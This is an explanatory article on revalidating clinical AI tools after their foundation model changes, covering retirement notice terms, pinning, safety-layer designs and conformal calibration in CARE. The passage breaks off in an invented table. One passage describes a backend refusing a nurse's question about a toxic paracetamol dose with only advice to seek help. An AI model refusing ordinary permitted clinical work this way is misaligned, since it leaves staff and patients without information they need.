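# Validating clinical AI when the language model beneath its safety layer changes

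## How the model beneath a clinical AI system comes to change

Clinical AI systems use artificial intelligence to help care for patients. Some read X-rays or predict sepsis. Newer ones work with text, answering patients' messages, writing up consultations and summarising charts. In *Safety from the Systems to Patient Levels*, Bitterman (2024) described these three uses to an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration as current or emerging.

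Many companies that sell such text tools rent a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose AI model that others can build products on, instead of training their own language model. They rent it from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and build the clinical part around it. The developer improves, replaces and eventually switches off the model on a schedule unrelated to any hospital's. A hospital can therefore approve a tool in March and have a materially different one by December, even if its staff have changed nothing.

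### One request, from button to signature

In a hypothetical but typical case, a doctor uses an AI tool to draft a discharge summary for a 78-year-old woman who is going home after a week with pneumonia. The tool combines her admission note, daily notes, blood results and list of medicines with the vendor's instructions in a block of text called a prompt. It sends the prompt to a data centre, along with the name of the model to use. The provider's filters screen the text, a router passes it to one of many servers, and a draft comes back a few seconds later.

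Before the doctor sees the draft, a checker pulls out every drug and dose and compares them with the medication list. It finds the patient's blood thinner at twice the right dose and marks the line in red. The doctor corrects the dose, rewrites two sentences and signs.

The tool's *backend* is the foundation model it calls at a given time. The checker is a *safety layer*, meaning one or more components around the backend that constrain, check or annotate what it does before anyone relies on it. The *deployed configuration* is the full system in use: the backend version, the prompt, the documents that the tool retrieves, the safety layer, the settings and the screen in front of the doctor. *Validation* means collecting evidence that this configuration is safe enough for its intended use. For example, pharmacists might review several hundred drafts and count the dangerous errors that the checker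 missed. This tests the checker only on drafts that one particular backend wrote.

### Upgrades and changes of supplier

The most orderly route is a planned upgrade, in which the vendor tries a newer model and decides to switch to it. The hospital learns of the change only if the vendor tells it. The old version usually remains available for some months. On the Azure cloud, Microsoft keeps the previous major version running until its retirement date, so customers can switch back. Customers there can also let a deployment update automatically to the current default version. The upgrade is still planned, but Microsoft chooses the date without knowing about the discharge tool, and gives at least two weeks' notice.

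A vendor or hospital may also change supplier, because another model is cheaper or because patient data can then stay on the hospital's own machines. The customer controls the timing of this change, and the old model remains available for as long as its owner sells it. Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025), in *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, describe the switch from inside IBM Japan. Developers first change the address to which the application sends its requests and confirm with a simple test call that the new model answers. But they then have to rework the prompts, which the team expects to take as much effort as building a new application, and repeat the old tests.

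### Retirement

Customers cannot opt out of a model's retirement. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in line with the number it serves. It also says it has announced the retirement of most of its models, a step called deprecation, around a year after release.

How much warning a customer gets depends on who sells the access. OpenAI publishes terms for its own programming interface (API), and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* covers Anthropic's. Microsoft sets its own dates for the models it sells through its Foundry service. Amazon Bedrock, the equivalent service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has two sets of rules: AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* for models launched before 7 September 2026, and AWS's *Model lifecycle* for those launched since. These were the terms in early December 2026:

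| Seller | Minimum notice | What happens on the last day | Recent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews; less if safety or compliance requires | Requests fail | GPT-5 and o3: notice 11 June 2026, shutdown 11 December 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Requests fail | Claude Opus 4.5: notice 23 November 2026, retirement 22 January 2027 |
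| Microsoft | End date set at launch, normally 18 months ahead; reminder at least 60 days before | Standard deployments move to the replacement, unless the customer opted out; then they stop | Two GPT-4o versions became GPT-5.1 on 31 March 2026 |
| AWS, older models | 6 months, after at least 12 months on sale in all | Requests fail | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice 8 October 2026, end 8 April 2027 |
| AWS, newer models | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Requests fail | GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms |

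Vendors can shorten these notice periods, and can also give less notice than their terms promise. In September 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* still specified six months' notice, so a clinical team that planned its re-testing around that figure has since lost two thirds of its time. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. That was three months' notice, although both appear to be general models, for which the terms promise six. A user complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". In some Asian regions, AWS gave about five weeks' notice for Claude 3 Haiku, from 10 October to 13 November 2026.

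Different sellers can also retire the same model on different dates. Anthropic's own API stopped offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, but AWS will sell it until April 2027. A cloud seller can instead retire a model before its developer does. A 2026 schedule from Microsoft listed GPT-4.1 for retirement three months before the date on OpenAI's API. A hospital that wants to know when its backend will be retired has to ask which model its vendor uses and which seller provides it.

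Warnings that a model will be retired go to the account holder, which for most bought-in tools is the vendor, so the buyer has to ask the vendor about them. Anthropic emails customers with active deployments on its own API, and advises those who use its models through a cloud platform to check the retirement dates instead of relying on an email.

Even when vendors get a full notice period, they may not be able to use all of it for testing, because the replacement model may not be settled when the period starts. Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, on the reasonable ground that an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers move. OpenAI names one at once and then revises it. An earlier 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by November the recommendation was GPT-6.1 Sol. A vendor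 that began testing promptly in June would have spent the summer on a model that OpenAI no longer recommends. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform, where customers could store and run their tests, to shut down on 30 November 2026, eleven days before GPT-5.

Clinicians who use the ordinary ChatGPT application get even less warning. When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, OpenAI removed older models from consumer accounts with no deprecation period (Willison, 2025), though it soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice when it removed GPT-4o from the application again, and made no change to the API (OpenAI, 2026).

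### Changes behind an unchanged name

So far somebody has at least announced something. A backend can also change while the tool goes on calling the same name.

Most often the model changes without anyone intending harm, because its name is an alias, a label that points to whichever version is newest. Many model names work this way. Google's 2025 documentation describes Gemini aliases that move to each new stable version without any change to the customer's code. The provider decides when the alias moves, and anyone who follows its documentation can find out. The older version stays available under its full name until the provider retires it. Intermediaries can make similar substitutions. After OpenAI retired several models in March 2026, the automation platform Make sent requests for them to GPT-4.1, while its menus might still display the old names, according to Make's *OpenAI model deprecations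 on March 26, 2026*. That case isn't clinical, but the same could happen to a clinical tool that reaches its model through an intermediary.

The provider can also leave the model alone and change the safety filters, the software that runs the model, or the routing of requests between servers. Customers may not be told, and they have no old version to return to, because officially the version never changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a case from 2025 in which three bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude Sonnet 4 with no change to the API. Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, and another fault put stray characters into the output. The change was unintended, and Anthropic explained it afterwards in a report.

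Providers have long said that the models behind their APIs don't change. Willison (2023) quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that "the models are static there", and Microsoft says the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) are fixed in its generally available models. They may well be right, and the Anthropic case doesn't contradict them, because a model's behaviour can change when the systems around it change, even if its weights don't. Chishti and colleagues point out that a customer who notices different output can't easily tell whether the cause is new weights, a new safety policy, a change in the serving system or ordinary randomness. Harada (2026), in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare*, encountered the simplest form of this problem in March 2026, when the consumer version of ChatGPT displayed a product label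 but no stable identifier for the build behind it.

### Pinning and its limits

The standard defence is *pinning*, which means calling a *snapshot* (a dated, fixed version of a model) by its full name instead of an alias. Any vendor of a clinical tool should pin where the provider allows it. Pinning solves the alias problem completely and lets the vendor choose, within limits, when to upgrade.

The first limit is the retirement date. On Azure, a deployment stops working on that date if the customer has refused automatic upgrades. If the customer has chosen no setting, Microsoft treats the deployment as one that should upgrade when the model expires. An unprepared vendor therefore ends up with either an untested model or no tool. For discharge summaries, having no tool is probably safer, because doctors can still write them by hand. This is less clear if a ward has arranged its staffing around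 the tool.

Waiting also makes the eventual change larger. A vendor that has stayed on a GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024 must leave it by January 2027, and OpenAI's recommended replacement is GPT-6 Luna, two numbered generations later. The vendor may be unable to test the replacement beforehand in the type of deployment it uses. When Microsoft moved its regional GPT-4o deployments to GPT-5.1, that model had not previously been available in regional deployments.

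Pinning a model also doesn't fix the rest of the configuration. Filters and routing can change around a pinned model, as Sonnet 4's users found, and providers can remove settings. Developers often lower a model's "temperature", a control on how much its wording varies, to make output more predictable. Anthropic removed that control for every model in the API version of 21 October 2026, and its newer models reject non-default values even under earlier API versions. A vendor that validated its tool at a low temperature cannot keep that setting when it moves to the new API version or to one of the newer models.

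Some customers can get more time with a retiring model. OpenAI may offer dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and AWS allows private arrangements between customer and provider, but Microsoft grants no extensions. Keeping the old model as an unused spare is risky on Bedrock, where customers may lose access to a retiring model after 15 days of inactivity. A hospital can keep a model permanently only by running a copy of the weights on its own machines, where no supplier can withdraw it. It must still keep the rest of the setup constant, and Harada recommends logging the hardware, the decoding settings and the degree of quantisation (the rounding of weights to save memory) along with the model's name. The hospital also forgoes any safety improvements in later models, which could leave patients worse off.

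### Local changes and prompt changes

A tool can become less safe even if its backend stays the same. The hospital might open a transplant unit, the laboratory might start reporting in different units, or a new guideline might halve a recommended dose. The software is still what the pharmacists validated, but it may no longer suit its inputs. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) lists such shifts for clinical laboratories, including changes in patients' ages, referral patterns, the season, and the mix of inpatients and outpatients. Staff have a fair chance of knowing about a local change because it happens in their own hospital, whereas a backend change is made elsewhere and can reach every hospital that uses the tool on the same day.

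The vendor makes changes to prompts or retrieval itself, and can keep both versions and undo a mistake quickly. These changes can still affect the model's answers. In a small test by Harada, altering the style or language around a question left all of ChatGPT's 36 paired choices the same, but reframing the question reversed three of them. Prompt changes and backend changes also tend to arrive together, since a new model usually needs a reworked prompt. If the drafts then get worse, the vendor won't know which change is to blame unless it has also tested them separately.

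### Why a new backend reopens the old evidence

Suppose that pharmacists review 1,000 drafts from the discharge tool. (All the numbers here are invented.) The old backend makes 50 dangerous medication errors. Forty are wrong doses, and 10 are omissions, where the draft doesn't mention that the doctors stopped a drug. The checker catches 36 of the wrong doses but only 2 of the omissions, because it looks for what is in the draft. The other 12 errors reach the doctor.

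The vendor then moves to a better model, which makes 40% fewer dangerous errors. In 1,000 drafts it makes 30, of which 10 are wrong doses and 20 are omissions. The checker is unchanged and catches the same share of each kind as before, 9 of the 10 wrong doses and 4 of the 20 omissions. The remaining 17 errors reach the doctor, which is more than before, so the tool as a whole has become more dangerous.

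The old validation was sound, but its figure of 12 in 1,000 depended on the mix of mistakes that one backend made. The example is also optimistic, because it assumes that the checker will catch each kind of error at the same rate with a new model. A new model might list medicines in a table where the old one wrote sentences, and a checker built to find doses in sentences could miss most of the doses.

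## How safety layers are built and what "model-agnostic" means

The discharge tool's checker would miss doses in a table because its designers expected sentences. Every safety layer depends on an assumption like this about the backend, and the assumption varies with the design. Four designs are common, and one product can combine several.

### Rules and drug-database checks

The simplest layer is a set of deterministic rules, ordinary program code that always gives the same result for the same input. The program takes a drug, a dose and perhaps the patient's weight and kidney function, looks up the drug in a database, and returns a pass, a warning or a block. Testers can run such a rule through thousands of combinations. Their results remain valid when the vendor changes the model, because whether a dose exceeds the maximum doesn't depend on which model wrote it.

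Before any rule can run, software has to turn the language model's prose, such as "apixaban five mg twice a day", into a drug, a number, a unit and a frequency. This extraction step depends on how the model writes, so it can fail when the model changes. If it finds no doses in a summary for a patient with nine medicines, the vendor's code can either let the draft through or hold it back because some doses should be there. Holding it back is more annoying in ordinary use but much safer after a model change.

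A rule can also trigger a fixed response. Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, normally answers in free text. If it detects high-risk content such as suicidal thoughts, it shows a button that calls 911 or contacts a crisis line, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). The button is easy to test, but the detection is harder to test because people express despair in so many ways. In a product like this, if a separate program reads the user's messages, the evidence about detection remains largely valid when the language model changes. It doesn't if the language model itself does the detecting, because replacing the model also replaces the detector.

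### A clinical module that steers the conversation

Limbic, a company that sells AI tools for mental health care, puts a separate clinical system called the Limbic Layer between the patient and the language model. According to Limbic's *Our Science*, the layer processes each message before the language model can answer, and may refer a patient who seems at risk to a human. Otherwise, it adds relevant clinical information to the message, along with instructions for the model. The model then writes a reply, which the layer screens before the patient sees it. The layer includes machine-learning models that Limbic trained on clinical data.

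Suppose a patient writes, "I messed up one presentation and now everyone knows I'm useless." A module of this kind might classify the thought as an overgeneralisation and instruct the backend to ask about the evidence for it before offering reassurance, leaving the wording to the backend.

Developers can also steer a model entirely or almost entirely through its prompt. In *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* (2025), Boit and Patil propose MIND-SAFE, a conceptual design that checks the input for risk and applies an ethical filter to the output. Developers and therapists together write standing instructions that set the model's role, tone and limits. Boit and Patil leave testing to future research.

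All steering assumes that the backend follows instructions in roughly the way its predecessor did. Limbic says that its instructions make the model's replies "extremely reliable", and that its output checks can confirm whether the model complied. That reliability depends on the particular pairing of module and model. A newer model might interpret "ask about the evidence" more literally and start to cross-examine the user, or it might put its own developer's rules about mental health ahead of Limbic's.

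### The Limbic Layer trial

Limbic has also run the most direct test of whether one layer can help several models. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised, double-blind trial with 227 participants. They had live, unscripted sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment. Some talked to a standalone model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), some to one of the same models with the Limbic Layer added, and the rest to a licensed human therapist.

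*AI Outperformed Therapists*, an account of the trial by the care provider Emora Health, adds that the participants were adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety. All the sessions took place in text, and six therapists made up the human arm. The researchers had preregistered the trial, meaning they filed their plan in advance.

Twenty-two expert clinicians rated the anonymised transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which has a maximum score of 66 and a competence threshold of 40, according to PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*.

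Models with the layer scored 43% higher on average than the same models without it. Limbic reports in its press release, *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, that the clinicians preferred the layered versions 82.7% of the time on criteria that included avoiding harm to patients. It also reports that 74.3% of the AI sessions scored higher than the top tenth of human sessions. However, the participants' own ratings of the AI and the human therapists did not differ significantly.

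Limbic's own team led the study, and Therapist Brief, a newsletter for clinicians, noted the company affiliations in its coverage. Blind rating protects well against favouritism in the scoring, but not against researchers' earlier choices, such as how carefully to prompt the standalone models used for comparison. The text format probably also disadvantaged the human therapists more than it did the models, since therapists normally rely on voices and faces.

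The company also analysed 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 people who used its app outside the trial. Those with the most exposure to the layer had a recovery rate of 51.7%, against 32.8% for those with less. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the trial. The layer is most active during structured therapy sessions, so high exposure partly reflects more therapy, and people who are getting better may also be more likely to continue. Some users were also seeing a human therapist.

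Rollwage and colleagues report that the layer raised performance equally across all four models. This is a real advance on an earlier preprint, *The Limbic Layer*, which had compared the layer only with GPT-4. But the company's summary of the trial gives no separate score for each model and no exact versions, and the sample is too small to give the claim of equal improvement much support. If the three arms were the same size and the four models shared the AI arms evenly, each model had about 19 sessions with the layer and 19 without it. Scores on this scale can vary a great deal between sessions. In another study, covered by PsyPost, a single chatbot reached the competence threshold in 30 of its 65 sessions. With only 19 sessions in each group, the layer could easily help one model quite a bit more than another without anyone being able to tell.

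Nineteen sessions are also too few to assess rare dangers well. Even if a system produced no harmful reply in any of them, it could still produce one in up to about 15% of sessions, at the usual 95% confidence level.

A hospital whose vendor is about to change models needs to know whether the safety layer will work with models that didn't exist at the time of the trial. The results from four model families are some evidence that it will. The families come from four developers, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on one company's models, and it could plausibly continue because later models will follow written instructions too. Still, four is a small sample. Even if the four were drawn at random from all the models Limbic might ever use, four successes out of four would be statistically compatible with a layer that fails to help on half of them. Later models also aren't random draws, since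 they come after the tested models and may differ from all four in the same direction.

The size of the benefit is especially unlikely to carry over. A standalone model that scores 46 out of 66 can gain at most 20 points, or about 43%. A model that starts higher has less room to improve. The layer could therefore add very little to a good enough newer model, or might even lower its score, without having become worse itself.

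### A fixed protocol with a language model for the talking

UpDoc, a Californian company, uses a stricter design. Its app tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, but the conversational part plays no role in calculating the dose. The doctor first enters a treatment plan, which covers the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by keypad, voice or chat. According to the clearance file from the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025), the app calculates the next dose "solely" from the doctor's plan.

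The calculation works within fixed limits. By default, the dose can change by no more than 20% at a time. It can increase only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, but can decrease daily. Repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that takes medical software through FDA review, infers a likely sequence of steps from FDA's documents and UpDoc's patents. The language model turns what the patient says into structured facts, such as a glucose reading with a time. The software checks those facts and asks the patient to confirm them. The protocol then calculates the dose, and the conversational part tells the patient what it is. If this is right, the model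 is unlikely to invent a dose, and the danger is that it passes the wrong facts to the protocol.

For instance, a patient might say, "One-eighty before breakfast. No, that was yesterday, today it's one-ten." If the model records 180, the protocol may correctly apply the doctor's rule to the wrong number and raise the dose. The 20% limit would restrict the increase, so a patient on 20 units could be told to take 24 but not 40. Another patient might mention feeling "a bit shaky on Tuesday", which can be a sign of low blood sugar. The symptom rule helps only if the model records the remark as a symptom. If a new model doesn't, the rule won't trigger, even though nobody has changed the protocol.

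A fixed protocol therefore depends on the backend to report the facts and repeat the resulting instructions accurately. FDA's two public documents on UpDoc give no error rate for either task. UpDoc tested its software, its cybersecurity and whether people could operate the app safely, but did no clinical testing for the clearance. Innolitics traces the product back to a randomised trial at Stanford of a voice-based system for managing insulin. That trial ended in December 2022, more than a year before UpDoc publicly described a product built on large language models. The trial may be decent evidence for delivering a doctor's protocol through a voice interface, but it can't show how accurately today's model interprets what patients say.

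### What FDA cleared

The record is unclear on whether FDA has cleared a product that contains a language model. In June, UpDoc (2026) announced clearance for what it called the first medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". In September, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A government spokesperson had told the publication that FDA had not yet authorised a device enabled by generative AI. The article quoted UpDoc's chief executive on FDA's plans but didn't mention the company's claim.

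FDA cleared UpDoc (K253281) on 23 December 2025 as a drug dose calculator substantially equivalent to an older one called d-Nav. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service" among the app's components, and the clearance file describes voice and chat as ways of entering data. Neither document mentions a language model or AI.

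When UpDoc made its announcement, Innolitics was unsure whether it concerned this clearance or a newer one that FDA had not yet published. The spokesperson's statement makes a newer one unlikely. The law firm Steptoe, in *The Weekly Inference*, also takes the announcement to refer to the December clearance. UpDoc and FDA are probably describing the same product in different ways. UpDoc describes the technology in its chat interface, and FDA describes the function it reviewed, which is arithmetic on a doctor's plan.

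A hospital can't treat FDA's clearance of UpDoc as evidence about any particular language model. News coverage from 2024, cited by Innolitics, reported that UpDoc used models from Google as well as GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud, but FDA's documents don't identify a model or version. The documents list changes that UpDoc may make without a new application, such as adding languages or newly approved insulins, but switching to a new language model isn't among them. All the listed changes must preserve the "deterministic insulin dosing logic".

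### Checkers that read the finished output

The discharge tool uses a fourth design, in which the layer checks the backend's finished draft, ideally against the patient's record, and can flag or block it. The checker can be a set of rules, a classifier trained on examples of bad output, or a second language model. Limbic's screening of replies works this way, as would the filter that Boit and Patil propose, so the same product can include both a steering module and an output checker.

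A checker of this kind has few technical requirements, because every language model produces text. But its design relies on an unstated assumption that unsafe drafts will keep resembling the ones its developers used to build it. Many checkers give each draft a risk score and flag those above a threshold. The developers chose that threshold using labelled drafts from the backend they had at the time, so equally dangerous drafts from a new backend may score below it.

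Unlike blocking, flagging also depends on how the doctor responds. If a new model's writing style sets off three times as many false alarms, doctors will start to ignore the flags. Patients would then be less safe even if the checker caught as many errors as before.

### Three claims in one word

When a vendor describes a layer as "model-agnostic", it may mean that the layer connects to any model, that it improves any model, or that its measured error rate holds for any model. These claims need different evidence, and the designs do very differently on them:

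| Design | Connects to any model | Improves any model | Measured error rate holds for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and database checks | Yes, if the software can extract drugs and doses | Yes, for errors that the rules cover | For the rules, yes; for the extraction, no |
| Steering module | Yes, if the model accepts instructions | Plausible; Limbic reports equal gains on four models | No; the model carries out every instruction |
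| Fixed protocol | Yes, if the model can supply the facts in the right form | Yes, by taking the dose calculation away from it | For the calculation, yes; for collecting and relaying facts, no |
| Output checker | Yes | Nearly always, but perhaps by very little | No |

Connection is the cheapest claim to prove. One successful test call, like the one that began IBM Japan's migrations, is enough.

The claim that a layer improves any model is more informative for some designs than for others. A checker that only blocks drafts can't add unsafe output, so it reduces unsafe output for almost every model. A buyer learns very little from this, because it would also be true of a checker that catches one error in a thousand. Such a checker could also do harm, for example by blocking a good summary that a patient's family doctor needs. A steering module can make a good model worse by giving it a bad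 instruction, so the claim is more substantive for this design, which is why Limbic needed a trial.

The claim about error rates matters most for safety, and the Limbic trial doesn't test it. Limbic's publicised results are competence scores and preferences, with no figure for how often an unsafe reply gets through. Across all four designs, an error rate is sure to carry over only for a part that always handles the same input the same way and receives it in a form no backend can alter. UpDoc's dose calculation comes close, because a glucose reading of 110 leads to the same dose whichever model recorded it, but the whole app doesn't, because somebody still has to check that the patient said 110.

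FDA seems to be thinking along similar lines. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it proposed evaluating the final device as configured for use, rather than the foundation model alone, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

### How a safer model can make a less safe system

The *residual error rate* is the share of cases in which an unsafe output gets past the safety layer. It is the product of two numbers:

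**residual error rate = raw unsafe rate × share of unsafe outputs that the layer misses**

The raw unsafe rate is the share of cases in which the backend produces unsafe output before the layer screens it. If the product has a steering module, testers should measure this rate with the module switched on, because the module changes what the backend writes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the old model is unsafe in 4% of cases and the layer misses 10% of those, so the residual error rate is 0.4%. The vendor then moves to a new model that is unsafe in only 2% of cases, but the layer misses 30% of those, which raises the residual error rate to 0.6%. The system now lets through 50% more unsafe outputs, even though the new model produces half as many.

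A vendor could easily expect the opposite, because it has good evidence that the new model makes half as many errors and it hasn't changed the layer. If it assumes that the layer will still miss 10% of the model's errors, it will predict a residual error rate of 0.2%, a third of the true figure. At the new model's error rate, the layer can miss up to 20% of errors before the system becomes less safe than it was.

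The formula is true by definition, but it is a mistake to treat the share of missed errors as a property of the layer alone. That share is an average over the different kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is, which depends on the backend. The discharge checker from earlier missed 10% of wrong doses and 80% of omissions with both models. But most errors were wrong doses with the old model and omissions with the new one, so the overall share it missed rose from 24% to 57%.

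### Why the layer starts to miss more

Better models tend to stop making the obvious errors first, which are often the ones a checker catches most easily. An older model might write 50 mg of apixaban, a blood thinner, where the doctor had prescribed 5 mg, and any drug database would reject it. A newer one might write 5 mg for a patient prescribed 2.5 mg. Both are normal doses, so a check against the permitted range would miss the error, and only a comparison with the patient's prescription would catch it. The remaining errors are fewer and more plausible, and the doctor who signs the summary is also more likely to miss them.

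Format changes can do more damage because they can disable a check for every kind of error at once. The new model might use brand names where the old one used generic names, or write "10 mg daily in two doses" where the checker expects the size of each dose. Even a change that makes drafts easier to read can do this. These failures are fairly easy to find if someone looks at how many doses the checker extracts per draft as well as how many it flags.

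A less obvious factor is that most backends refuse some requests, which adds a filter that the vendor never designed and may never have measured. If the old model declined to suggest doses for children and the new one answers, the checker will have to assess children's doses for the first time, perhaps with only adult limits in its database. If the new model refuses more than the old one, a nurse who asks how much paracetamol is toxic, with a patient waiting, may only get polite advice to seek professional help. A checker that searches for dangerous statements will pass this response, because the danger is that it omits the toxic dose.

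Finally, the check may not run at all. In some products, the language model decides whether to request the drug-database search, which developers term a tool call. A new model may skip the search more often and answer from what it learned in training. The database is as accurate as before, and a log of failed checks shows nothing unusual because skipped checks aren't recorded as failures. Even a modest skip rate could produce the invented figures above. If the layer misses 10% of unsafe outputs when the check runs, and the new model skips the check in 22% of unsafe cases, the layer will miss about 30% overall. A vendor can prevent this particular failure by having its own code run the check on every draft.

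## Error-rate guarantees and why a new model requires recalibration

The vendor of the discharge tool built a checker and then measured how much it missed. It could instead have chosen an acceptable error rate first and set the checker's threshold to meet it. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this for medical summaries in *CARE*. Their safety layer, developed mainly at Stanford, leaves the backend's summary unchanged and marks the sentences a clinician should review.

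CARE checks for *hallucinations*, which are summary sentences that the source text doesn't support, and *omissions*, which are important source sentences that the summary leaves out. Bedi and colleagues describe the layer as "model-agnostic" and add in the same sentence that users can recalibrate it for different summarisers. "Model-agnostic" therefore applies to CARE's procedure for setting thresholds, which works with any backend, but not to the thresholds themselves.

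### From reference labels to flags

Setting up CARE requires calibration documents, each consisting of a source text and the backend's summary of it. A strong model, GPT-5, gives every sentence yes-or-no *reference labels*. It labels whether the source supports each summary sentence. For each source sentence, it labels whether the content is important, using a human-written summary as a guide, and whether the backend's summary includes that content.

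In live use there is no human-written summary, so CARE uses a cheaper judge, GPT-5-mini, to rate each sentence five times. For support, a rating of "supported" counts as 1, "partial" as 0.5 and "unsupported" as 0, and the average is the sentence's score. CARE flags every summary sentence that scores at or below a threshold. It uses the reference labels only to choose that threshold.

Bedi and colleagues give one complete example, a visit note about a 58-year-old man with heart failure who became breathless while playing tennis on a hot day. With the threshold at 0.70, CARE flags 6 of the note's 33 sentences in red. Two of them are unsupported according to GPT-5's labels: an instruction to monitor his blood pressure and a statement that the nurse would explain how to take his medicines. The other four count as false alarms. CARE also highlights 6 of the conversation's 38 turns in blue as possible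 omissions. These include both real omissions, one of which is the doctor's remark that the patient has no vision problems. The clinician then decides what to change.

### Conformal risk control

The threshold of 0.70 comes from conformal risk control. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines the method's *loss* as a number that is high when the system does badly on a case, and its *risk* as the average loss. In CARE, a document's loss is 1 if at least one hallucinated sentence goes unflagged, and 0 otherwise. The risk is therefore the share of documents with an unflagged hallucination, which is the residual error rate from the previous section, counted by document.

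Raising the threshold flags more sentences, so it can never let more hallucinations through. At a threshold of 1, CARE flags everything and misses nothing. But every flag costs the clinician time, so the aim is to find the lowest threshold that is still safe enough. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved that the following rule finds one:

**(n / (n + 1)) × empirical loss + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ target**

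Here n is the number of calibration documents, and the empirical loss is the share of them that contain an unflagged hallucination. Suppose the target is 15% and k of 200 documents fail. The left-hand side is then (k + 1) / 201, so k can be at most 29, which gives 14.9%. Thirty failures would be exactly 15% of the 200 documents, but the left-hand side would be 15.4%, so the rule would reject the threshold.

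The extra 1 stands for the next patient. If that patient's document were already in the pile, making 201, and all of them were labelled, the threshold could be set at the lowest value at which no more than 30 fail. Provided all the documents come from the same population, the next patient's is equally likely to be any of the 201, so the chance that it is one of the failures is at most 30 in 201, or just under 15%. In reality that document has no label, so the rule counts it as a failure and allows only 29 among the other 200. The resulting threshold is at least as strict as the one that all 201 labels would give.

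The proof assumes nothing about how the summariser works or how good the judge is, so the method suits a backend that the vendor can't inspect. But it requires that a stricter threshold never makes the result worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the risk can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. Flagging satisfies the condition, but rewriting low-scoring sentences might not, because it could add errors.

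With finely graded scores and 200 documents, the risk should be within about one percentage point of the target. CARE's scores are coarser because the average of five such ratings can take only 11 values. Moving the threshold by one step can therefore take the risk from above the target to far below it, in which case clinicians get more flags than the target requires.

### Omissions, and why 19 documents are the minimum

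A source sentence is an omission only if it is both important and missing, so CARE sets two thresholds, one for each score. The target is again an average across documents, with no more than 15% of a document's true omissions left unhighlighted.

The two thresholds can be combined in 441 ways, and the combination with the best results may have achieved them by chance. CARE therefore tests the combinations in an order fixed in advance, starting with the one that highlights everything. A combination passes only if, assuming its true risk were above 15%, the chance of results as good as those observed would be 5% or less. CARE stops at the first failure and, from the combinations that passed, uses the one that gives clinicians the least to read. This procedure, called Learn-Then-Test, gives 95% confidence that the average risk is no higher than 15%.

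The test can't pass anything with fewer than 19 calibration documents. Suppose that CARE misses every omission in 15% of documents and none in the rest. The chance that n documents show no miss is 0.85 to the power n, which is 5.4% for 18 documents and 4.6% for 19. With 18, a perfect record could too easily be luck, so CARE falls back on highlighting the entire source. By the same arithmetic, the minimum is 29 documents for a 10% target, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports the same limit on question-answering tasks, where 25 labelled cases were too few to certify any threshold at a 10% target.

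Calibrating on more documents than the minimum mainly reduces how much text people have to read. On long hospital discharge records, CARE highlighted an average of 330 source sentences per record when calibrated on 25 documents and 249 when calibrated on 100.

Adding an untested filter can break the error-rate guarantee. Bedi and colleagues calibrated the importance threshold alone and then removed sentences that the judge marked as already covered by the summary. The average share of omissions missed rose to between 19% and 50%, above the target on every dataset. A vendor could easily make this mistake by adding a filter after clinicians complain about too many alerts.

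### How a new summariser breaks the guarantee

The guarantee depends on the calibration documents and the live ones coming from the same population. A case in CARE is a source text together with a summary, and a new model writes every summary differently. Changing the backend therefore changes the population, even if the hospital, the patients and the notes stay the same.

The following numbers are invented. The vendor has 200 calibration documents and a 15% target, so at most 29 can fail:

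| Threshold | Old model: documents that fail | Old model: sentences flagged | New model: documents that fail | New model: sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | 11% | 53 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 27 | 14% | 44 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 19% | 36 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 13 | 26% | 28 | 33% |

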